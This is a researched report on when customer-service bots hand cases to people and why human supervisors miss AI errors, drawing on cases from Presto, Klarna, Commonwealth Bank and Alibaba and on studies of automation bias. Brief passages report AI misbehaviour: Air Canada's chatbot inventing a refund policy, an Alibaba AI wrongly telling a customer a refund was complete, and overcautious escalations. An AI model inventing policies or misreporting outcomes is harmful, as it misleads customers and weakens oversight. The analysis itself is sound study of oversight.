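Users escalated 10.0% of sessions with GPT-4 and 8.4% with GPT-3.5, but with fewer than 400 sessions between the two models, the trial could easily have missed a difference of several points in either direction. GPT-4 cost 7.5 cents a question and GPT-3.5 cost 0.3 cents. The trial is still good evidence that people escalate less when they can describe a problem in their own words than when they must find it on a menu. But because both models are now obsolete, its 7.9% figure is a poor guide to how often people would escalate with a current model.

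### Presto's uncounted workers

Presto Automation, an American company, sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In presentations to investors between January 2022 and January 2023, it claimed "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC found that both terms meant only that the restaurant's own staff had not stepped in.

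In September 2022, Presto began installing a version built on its own technology. The software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, who typed in every order. The system then read a confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed workers for about 70% of orders.

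The first version's true containment rate was therefore zero. Presto's executives knew this, and in January 2023 one of them objected that the company was advertising 95% to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The rates for Presto's largest customer came from another company, whose technology ran the system there, and Presto had passed them on without verifying them.

Presto's rate was too high even by the company's own definition. In December 2023, after learning of the regulator's investigation, Presto disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% and that only some reached 95%.

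Counting only restaurant staff makes sense for a restaurant manager, who wants to know whether someone has to leave the kitchen and put on a headset. It doesn't matter for that purpose who types the order in Manila. An investor, however, needs to know what the software can do and how many people the company must pay as sales grow. Presto's mistake was to give investors the manager's figure under a name that suggested no people were involved. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the order of 14 January 2025 required it to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine.

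### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024. OpenAI reported that in the first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, did as much work as 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and cut repeat enquiries by 25%.

The 25% is a relative reduction with no starting point given, so it could mean a fall from 40 repeat enquiries in every 100 to 30, or from 4 to 3. The number of agents depends on how many chats a person is assumed to handle at once. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations, each would have about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes of a 160-hour month. Klarna put the time customers had previously needed to resolve a problem at 11 minutes. The claim may still be right, because staff often handle several chats at once.

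An automated assistant can also hold a conversation but need a person to finish it. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, cites a test of Klarna's assistant by Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering. He found that it recited documents accurately and soon passed him to a person, and he described it as basically a filter on the way to customer support.

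In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna had reported equal satisfaction 15 months earlier. Either quality fell after the first month, or the satisfaction score didn't reflect some problems, perhaps because unhappy customers didn't fill in the survey.

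Klarna's return to hiring was much smaller than the headlines implied. By then it had taken on two freelance agents, in a pilot that let them choose their own hours, and it still wasn't replacing most employees who left. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped that freelancers like these would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outside firms. That change would leave the assistant in place.

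The assistant's share of the work seems to have grown since. CX Dive (2025) reports that in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. The figure of 700 is hard to reconcile with Klarna's filing for its stock market listing. The Information reports that the filing already gave a figure of more than 800 agents, along with savings of $39 million for 2024.

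Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year, close to the $39 million it later claimed. Both figures are Klarna's own, and some of the saving might have happened anyway, because its costs were already falling. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and then to $203 million in 2024. The fall was larger in the year before the launch ($47 million) than in the year of the launch ($37 million).

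### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot's job was to find out what each caller wanted and pass them to a suitable specialist where necessary. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff. It claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

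The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disagreed. Its account of the dispute, *WIN*, describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders taking calls. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank didn't blame the bot in its statement, but The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded calls had risen. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months.

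The share of calls a bot settles is not enough to predict staff workload, which also depends on how many calls come in. Suppose a line receives 20,000 calls a week and a bot settles 10% of them, leaving 18,000 for staff. If calls then rise to 23,000 and the bot still settles 10%, staff receive 20,700, more than they did before the bot arrived.

The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week also looks small for 45 jobs, since it comes to about 44 calls per person. If each person spent 30 hours a week on calls, the average call would have to last 40 minutes for that saving to make all 45 jobs unnecessary. The bank may have counted other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had identified the problem, but those would have had to free up a great deal of time.

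The bank continued with automation. By May 2026, its separate text chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats for a contractor in Johannesburg had lost their jobs. The 2025 reversal is therefore weak evidence that bots can't replace contact-centre staff. It more strongly supports the view that a company should wait to cut jobs until the number of calls reaching staff has fallen and stayed down.

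### What a low escalation rate can mean

An escalation rate depends on how many customers need a person and how many of those reach one. A rate of 10% can mean that one customer in ten needs a person and all of them get through. It can also mean that three in ten need a person and only a third get through, which leaves a fifth of all customers without the help they needed.

The Social Security figures give a rough idea of how large the second group can be. Callers tried to reach an employee in about 57 million calls, including those that ended in the queue or with a busy message, and succeeded in 33.1 million, or 58%. Many of the others presumably tried again, so more than 58% of people would have got through eventually, but each failed attempt still counts as a call that no employee had to take.

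Other customers don't know that they need a person. Air Canada's chatbot once invented a refund policy, and Ivanova reports that the airline had to refund the customer $880. That chat could count as a success when measured by containment rate.

A high fallback rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a weak bot, a cautious threshold, or a new stage with harder enquiries. In Utah, physicians considered almost a third of the AI's escalations overcautious, and a company could reduce such escalations without harming anyone.

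The shop could find out which explanation fits by showing a randomly chosen tenth of its customers a prominent button for reaching a person. If their escalation rate hardly rises above everyone else's, most customers who wanted a person could already find one. If it rises from 10% to 25% and their repeat contacts fall, customers the bot couldn't help had been having trouble reaching a person. If it rises and repeat contacts stay the same, many of the extra customers may prefer talking to people, and the shop has to decide whether to pay for that. It would need spare staff during the test, because if the extra customers meet a long queue and hang up, the result will mostly reflect the wait.

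## What happens when a person takes over

Escalation rates measure how often a case reaches a person, but not whether that person solves the problem. Alibaba's trial provides evidence on both, because it compared chats that began with an AI agent to chats that a person handled throughout.

### The Alibaba experiment

Wang and colleagues compared the 302 workers who supervised the AI with 345 who worked as before. Alibaba had randomly assigned workers to the two groups. Nobody used the AI in the first two weeks of August 2024. From 15 to 31 August, the AI attempted the supervisors' standardised chats, about 6% of the total, and the supervisors handled the rest themselves. They compared how each group's results changed between the two periods, so a busy week that affected both groups equally wouldn't distort the findings.

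The workers were remote freelancers who usually had about three chats open at once. The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, how the customer rated it from one to five, and whether the customer made contact again within seven days. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and the average rating was 3.6. They made contact again after 43% of chats, and the rate was about as high before the AI was introduced, so the workers were leaving many problems unsolved too.

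| Change caused by introducing the AI | Chats the AI could attempt | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15.5% shorter | 1.8% shorter | 3.1% shorter |
| Rating out of 5 | 0.41 lower | 0.09 higher | 0.06 higher (unclear) |
| Repeat contacts | 2.3 points higher (unclear) | 0.2 points higher (unclear) | 0.3 points higher (unclear) |

"Unclear" means chance could easily explain the difference. The paper reports the first reduction in duration as 16.8%, which is the change in logarithms treated as a percentage. That approximation is accurate only for small changes, so the durations here are converted to actual percentage changes.

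The AI made standardised chats faster, but customers liked them less. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had little effect on whether customers got their problems solved. That conclusion is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for repeat contacts runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

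The improvement in the other chats is more surprising because the AI took no part in them. Supervisors switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else, out of an average of 213. The researchers think that handing some routine work to the AI let supervisors concentrate on customers who needed a person.

The small gain in many chats slightly outweighed the large loss in a few. If both effects stayed the same size as the AI attempted more chats, the net gain would disappear once it reached about 18% of them, but both effects would probably change.

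### Results by type of takeover

The AI began 11,507 chats and finished 3,966 of them, or 34%, without a person taking over. That is roughly 2% of the supervisors' total workload. In the other chats, one of the two monitoring programs forced a transfer or the supervisor stepped in.

To see how these takeovers went, the researchers matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with chats that workers outside the AI group had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance.

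| What happened in the AI's chat | Matched chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| A monitor detected frustration or doubt | 954 | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6.0 points higher |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points lower (uncertain) |
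| The AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear difference |

Takeovers went well when the request was technical. Customers waited longer for a solution than those who had a person from the start, but they rated the service about the same and came back about as often.

Takeovers prompted by emotion went much worse. The chats lasted about 50% longer, customers gave much lower ratings, and more of them got in touch again. Results were better when supervisors stepped in on their own judgement. The 9.2 percentage point difference in repeat contacts between the two groups is unlikely to be chance, but the 0.4-point difference in ratings could be, because each comparison has only a few hundred rated chats.

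Human takeovers explain only part of the fall in ratings, since roughly two-thirds of it came from chats that the AI finished alone. Repeat contacts didn't rise in those chats, so Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated rather than its solutions. Some customers may instead have given up on the problem, which would also produce low ratings without repeat contacts. Either way, a company that looked only at escalated chats would miss most of its unhappy customers.

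### Why late takeovers may go worse

The frustration monitor tended to act late in a chat, after the customer's mood had worsened. Technical transfers and interventions by supervisors usually came earlier, when customers were less annoyed.

Workers also put less effort into the emotional chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and replied slightly more slowly. They took the initiative in 44% of emotional chats and about 57% of the others, for example by explaining or following up without being asked. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy. An LLM graded these qualities, and its grades matched those of two research assistants in at least 92% of a sample of 500 chats.

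Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after finding that their actions make no difference. They think a worker who takes over a chat with an angry customer may decide that it can't be saved. But an angry customer may also leave sooner or ignore questions, which would give the worker less chance to help. Some of the difference also comes from how the measures were constructed. Workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in emotional chats, compared with 60% to 65% in the others, largely because the AI had already talked for longer. The number of exchanges after the takeover was almost the same, at 5.1 compared with 5.4.

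The way workers were paid may also have reduced their effort. Alibaba paid them per chat, with a bonus for quality on chats the AI couldn't attempt. The paper mentions no such bonus for the AI's chats. If there was none, supervisors had a financial reason to focus on their other customers. That wouldn't explain why they did less for angry customers than for those with technical problems.

The experiment doesn't show that late takeovers caused the worse results. Alibaba randomised the workers, but not which chats escalated, when, or why. Matching can't fully correct for this because it uses only what was known at the start. Suppose a customer opens with a calm question, then becomes furious because the refund she wants isn't allowed. Her chat enters the emotional group, and the analysis compares it with human-handled chats that also began calmly, most of which probably stayed calm. She might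 have given a low rating even if a person had handled her chat from the start.

The same problem affects supervisors' own interventions, since they may have stepped in where they already knew the answer. The bias probably runs the other way for chats that the AI finished alone. These should have been easier than average, because neither monitor had forced a transfer and no supervisor had intervened, yet customers rated them almost a point lower.

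Alibaba could test the effect of timing by transferring a random selection of chats at the first sign of irritation and leaving the rest to the usual trigger. If the early transfers led to fewer repeat contacts overall, that would show that timing itself matters. The test would have to count every chat in both groups, including those in which the irritation would have passed without a person stepping in, because each unnecessary transfer takes up a supervisor's time.

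The researchers also suggest employing dedicated supervisors, who might notice frustration sooner. But they would deal with a steady stream of angry customers and could lose the skills that come from handling whole cases. The company might also lose the improvement in its other chats. The trial can't show whether dedicated supervisors would be better overall, because every supervisor in it also had their own customers.

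### Warm and cold transfers

At Alibaba, the person who took over had been responsible for the chat from the beginning. In many contact centres, the case goes to someone who knows nothing about it. In a cold transfer, the first agent puts the customer in a queue for a specialist and leaves, and the customer has to explain the problem again. In a warm transfer, the first agent introduces the customer and explains the problem to the specialist before leaving.

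Customers generally prefer warm transfers to cold ones. *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, reports a July 2023 survey of 202 Americans that used the example of a problem with home internet or a phone plan. About 72% chose a warm transfer. On average, respondents rated their satisfaction with warm transfers at 3.8 out of 5 and with cold ones at 2.5, based on their last experience or, if they had none, on what they expected.

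The survey is weak evidence that customers would accept a longer wait for a warm transfer. The paper reports that people preferred warm transfers even though they knew the wait might be longer, but the question it reproduces mentions the same possible wait for both kinds of transfer. The survey also doesn't separate the two benefits of a warm transfer, which are that someone stays on the line and that the customer doesn't have to repeat the story. Software can pass on the story much more easily than it can replace the person who stays on the line.

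The revised paper, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan's *Customer Service Operations* (2026), works out when a warm transfer is worth the agent's time. An agent tries possible solutions in a fixed order. After each failure, the agent can try the next one, transfer the customer warm or transfer the customer cold. A warm transfer takes up the agent's time, while a cold one takes up more of the specialist's. If time is counted in minutes, a cold transfer is cheaper when:

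*v* × (*h* − 1 + *E* + *C*) > extra specialist cost of a cold transfer

Here *v* is the value of a minute of the agent's time and *h* is the length of a warm handoff. *E* is the average wait for a specialist if none is free, and zero otherwise. *C* is the average gap between customers if a new one has just arrived, and zero otherwise. *C* is included on the assumption that new customers leave if the agent is busy. The 1 corrects for counting time in whole minutes.

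Suppose an agent's time is worth 50 cents a minute to the retailer and a warm handoff takes three minutes. On average, a specialist takes five minutes to become free and a new customer arrives every two minutes. Without an introduction, the specialist spends an extra $3 worth of time on the case.

| Situation | Agent's time lost | Value of that time | Cheaper transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist free, no new customer | 2 minutes | $1.00 | Warm |
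| Specialist free, new customer arriving | 4 minutes | $2.00 | Warm |
| No specialist free, no new customer | 7 minutes | $3.50 | Cold |
| No specialist free, new customer arriving | 9 minutes | $4.50 | Cold |

Here the agent should introduce the customer if a specialist is free, and otherwise leave the customer in the queue. But this calculation includes only the cost of the company's time. If a cold transfer also costs the retailer $2 in lost goodwill, its total cost rises to $5 and a warm transfer is cheaper in all four situations. The researchers account for customers' dislike of cold transfers in another part of their model, where customers choose between a chatbot, a person and going without help.

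How the company pays or penalises its agents can also affect their decisions. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, based on a call centre at an American bank, people transferred customers disproportionately rarely when doing so carried a financial penalty (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, 2023). Staff who are charged for each transfer may therefore keep cases they should pass on.

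In the model, a chatbot can only transfer customers cold, and its time costs the company almost nothing, so it tries every solution it has before giving up. This makes sense if failed attempts only take up the customer's time. The Alibaba results suggest that they may have a larger effect, in which case the bot should stop earlier.

Even with these limits, a bot can improve the service in the researchers' simulations. In one example without a bot, the best arrangement is three agents who transfer every case they can't solve at the first attempt. After the company adds a bot that resolves about 30% of its cases, the best arrangement is two agents who keep working on each case until they solve it. Profit rises from 1.70 to 2.82 per period in the model's units. The figures depend on assumed costs, but they show how a bot could reduce transfers between people by giving staff more time to finish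 the cases they start.

### What should travel with the case

A bot can't take responsibility for a customer as a colleague can, but it can pass on the conversation or write a summary, so the assumption that bots can't make warm transfers is partly out of date. The summary's contents matter a great deal, as an example chat in the Alibaba paper shows.

A customer paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI checked the order and replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The customer kept asking where the rest of the money was, and a worker took over. The worker asked the customer to confirm the order number, found that the missing amount was a service fee left out of the refund request, and refunded it.

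If the AI had summarised this case by giving only its own conclusion, the note would have read "refund complete, no fault found". That would have been worse than no note, because it might have persuaded the worker that the customer was wrong. A useful note would have given the order number, both amounts and the complaint in the customer's own words, and marked the AI's conclusion as something to check.

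The worker also needs to know what the bot has promised the customer, such as a refund by Friday, whether or not company policy allows it. Otherwise the worker may contradict the bot without realising it, and the customer will have to argue about what was said. The worker can also absorb these facts faster from a short note above the full transcript than from the transcript alone.

The note can remove most of the repetition, but it doesn't show the customer that anyone has read it. The worker can do that by opening with the problem, for example, "I can see that 55 of your refund is missing." This takes a few seconds and lets the customer correct a mistake in the note before the worker acts on it.

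### When the customer asks for a person

A customer can notice that a bot is failing before the software detects it. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said that companies were easier to deal with when they used generative AI, which writes text and holds conversations. But 87% said it was essential that companies using it also offer a way to reach a person.

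People can value an option that they rarely use, so this doesn't mean that 87% of customers want a person every time. In Microsoft's trial, developers who used the newer bot could ask for an engineer, and did so in fewer than 8% of sessions. The option may also make people more willing to use a bot. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person if necessary.

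A customer's request for a person is also evidence about whether the bot will succeed. Suppose the retailer's bot solves 70% of the cases it begins, and 10% of the customers it would help ask for a person, compared with 40% of those it would fail. In every 100 cases, 7 requests come from customers the bot would have helped and 12 from customers it would have failed. The bot's chance of success after a request is therefore 7 in 19, or 37%, far below the retailer's threshold of 86%. It should hand the case to a person, even if its confidence score hasn't changed.

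A request for a person in the first message is harder to interpret because the bot hasn't answered anything yet. The customer may prefer people, or may already have tried other sources of help. Gartner found that, in their most recent service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. Someone who has just had half an hour of bad advice from one chatbot has good reason not to try another.

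The bot can reasonably make one offer at this point, such as "I can track your parcel now, or you can wait about four minutes for a colleague." This informs the customer without blocking the way to a person. Making the customer ask four times, as the fictional bank's policy described earlier does, is much harder to justify. The Alibaba study didn't count customers' requests separately, so it can't show how much harm a refusal does. But a customer who has to keep asking is likely to become frustrated, like the customers who gave the lowest ratings.

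Gartner advises companies not to make generative AI a required first step for every issue. It says that customers forced through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. Delaying the handoff too long can therefore reduce the number of cases a company automates later.

### Legal rights to a person

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), forbids companies from relying on automated answering alone. Customers who contact a company by phone or electronically have a legal right to ask for a person at any point, starting from the main menu. That person must reply in real time and identify themselves.

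The law covers basic services such as water, energy and transport, whatever the size of the company. It also covers any other company with at least 250 employees, €50 million in annual turnover or €43 million in assets. Industry-specific rules take precedence, and banks and insurers mainly follow their own. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide from a certification company, gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline for compliance.

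Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. This wording mixes a limit on the average wait with a requirement that 95% of customers get through within three minutes. If the retailer's 12 staff receive 100 requests an hour, the retailer meets the first standard, with a mean wait of 1.3 minutes, but not the second, because only about 83% of customers get through in time. Meeting the second would take 14 staff.

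A company could also meet the limit by having its bot escalate fewer cases unprompted, which would free staff to answer customers who ask. But mistakes that customers don't notice could then go uncorrected. The retailer should therefore track the bot's unprompted escalations separately from those that customers request. It will need records of the requests anyway, because the law makes companies responsible for proving that they comply.

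A customer can reach a person without getting the decision reviewed. For example, after the retailer's bot refuses a refund, an employee might simply repeat the refusal and explain that she can't change it in the system. Under the Spanish law, a dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor or the quality department, who must respond during the same call or chat, or later that working day if a transfer would take three minutes or more. This part of the law doesn't require the supervisor to reconsider the decision or have the power to reverse it, although other articles cover how companies must resolve complaints.

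A right to review would require someone with the authority to change the result to examine the facts again. It wouldn't require an immediate conversation, so a customer could submit evidence online and receive a reasoned decision a week later. For a missing parcel, quick access to a person may be enough, since the customer mainly needs someone to find it. A customer whose account the system has closed for suspected fraud needs a review, because an employee who answers within three minutes but can't reopen the account is of little use.

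## Why human supervisors miss errors

Some of Alibaba's supervisors took over chats before either monitoring program had detected a problem. Many organisations rely on people to do this all day, watching a system that is nearly always right and catching its rare errors. People are bad at this for several reasons.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

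Automation makes it harder for operators to take over because it deprives them of practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They may not know the plant's current state, whereas operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training.

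A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator, but then asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. This is less of a problem for the retailer's bot, since an employee can look up an order and read the refund policy as well as the bot can. The employee's problem is having the time and a reason to check.

### One dangerous request in 1,000

Suppose a bot prepares refunds and account changes, and an employee approves or refuses each one. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, such as a refund to a stranger's card, an employee who reviews 200 requests a day will see a dangerous one about every five days, and won't see any on 82% of days.

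If the employee approves every request without reading it, 99.9% of those decisions will be right. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, so a manager can hardly tell the two apart by their approval rates. Carefully reading the day's 200 requests, at two minutes each, takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the retailer pays for over 33 hours of reading for each dangerous request. At ten seconds each, the employee finishes in 33 minutes.

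Careful reviewers also refuse some harmless requests by mistake. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer catches every dangerous request but wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, only about one refusal in 11 is justified. Colleagues who have to sort out the other ten may press the reviewer to refuse less often.

### Attention fades

Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

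A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen when a safety plan relies on such attention. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Once the software determined that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, partly to let the human operator take control.

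The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule in videos recorded inside its cars, although it seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem.

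This crash happened about 19 minutes after the car began driving itself, so the half-hour limit doesn't explain it. The operator may have stopped watching because watching had seldom made any difference. One crash can't show how often other operators looked away, but a written rule and a camera that supervisors rarely checked were clearly not enough to keep her watching.

### Trust in a wrong answer

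Someone can pay close attention to a system's answer and still wrongly accept it. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

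Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice.

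Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors would have done better without it. The AI's error rate was also unrealistically high. Users have many chances to become suspicious of a system that is wrong half the time, and doctors might be less alert to errors from one that is wrong 2% of the time.

Experienced supervisors miss fewer errors, but they still miss many. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

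These results are compatible with the Swedish trial in which radiologists found more cancers with AI. Advice can improve decisions on average and still mislead people when it is wrong, and a supervisor's job is to catch those errors.

### Approval by habit

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied how doctors at a hospital campus in Singapore responded to a new alert as they saw it repeatedly. The alert warned that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. Between March 2017 and December 2018, 1,152 doctors received it 66,049 times. They dismissed 91.2% of the alerts, and dismissed 72.5% within three seconds. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert at first exposure and 2.4 seconds at the 60th. Dismissal times were similar for interns and senior specialists.

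The researchers also gave each doctor a habit score, which starts at 0 and can approach 1. After each alert it changes as follows:

new score = old score + *α* × (*d* − old score)

Here *d* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and *α* determines how fast habits form. With *α* at 0.05, 14 dismissals in a row bring the score to 0.51, and 60 bring it to 0.95. A rise of one standard deviation in a doctor's score was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between doctors.

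Many of these dismissals may have been reasonable. The alert came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone acted on it, so each patient set off more than 30 alerts on average. A doctor who opened the record to check a blood test might sensibly leave the catheter to a colleague, and a doctor who already knows the alert's text needs less time to read it. But when dismissing alerts is usually right, it can become a habit. Wang, Goh and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million warnings about drug reactions in 2014, about 5.5 million of them wrongly. By that estimate, more than 90% of the dismissals were appropriate, so clinicians had little reason to slow down for the rest.

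The evidence that responses to alerts weaken over time is mixed. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed six new reminders at clinics in and around New York and found no steady decline in how often clinicians accepted them.

The retailer's employee gets through the queue fastest by approving rather than dismissing. Otherwise the situation is much the same, with hundreds of similar requests and almost no consequences for approving too quickly.

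### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths. The study was observational, so a change in the patients examined without AI could explain part of the fall.

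A Norwegian trial found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
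|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI's help. Their later rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of lasting improvement, because the difference from their starting rate almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven had started below the group's average and did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's rate.

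The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, perhaps because they never came to depend on it. Training with AI may help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies.

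A doctor who uses this kind of AI still steers the instrument and inspects the bowel. The retailer's staff would lose far more practice if they stopped handling refunds and only approved them. The colonoscopy studies therefore provide little evidence about Bainbridge's more serious worry, that later generations of supervisors will never have done the work by hand.

### How well the remedies work

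**Fewer requests.** In the New York clinics, Ancker and colleagues also compared 112 clinicians who together received more than 1.2 million reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, so two more would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance was also lower among clinicians who got more repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. The study was not an experiment, and Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

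For the retailer, the case for sending the employee fewer requests depends less on psychology. If software can safely clear 800 of every 1,000 requests, the employee reviews 40 a day instead of 200 and has ten minutes for each instead of two. One request in 200 is now dangerous. But if the software mistakenly clears a tenth of the dangerous requests, an employee who used to catch half of them must catch 56% of the rest to stop as many as before. The approval rate is a poor measure of the change, since it can fall simply because the employee no longer sees the easy requests.

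The retailer could measure how often the employee misses dangerous requests by adding two fake ones a day, set up so that approving them has no effect. This would give 40 results in 20 days, while waiting for 40 real dangerous requests would take 200 days. If the employee missed 12 of the 40 fake requests, the true miss rate would probably be between 18% and 45%, provided that the fake requests are as hard to spot as real ones.

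Test requests may also keep people alert, but this is less certain. Bainbridge warns against making a system fail more often to hold the operator's attention, because the operator will stop trusting it. Telling staff that some requests are tests, and revealing each one afterwards, should reduce this loss of trust. But staff may then learn to recognise the tests without getting better at noticing real dangers.

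Employees who decide before they see the bot's answer can't simply copy it, although they may still change their minds afterwards. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* offers a little evidence on this. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw a language model's output and answered again. When the output was misleading, their second answers were often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. This doesn't show whether deciding first protects people. The estimate is extremely imprecise, and it combines unchanged answers with worse ones, even though a good supervisor should keep a correct answer.

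This remedy also takes away most of the time that automation saves, because the employee has to work out every case. The retailer could limit it to expensive requests and a random sample of the others.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan and also a preprint, tested a way to make doctors more sceptical of AI advice. In the study, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

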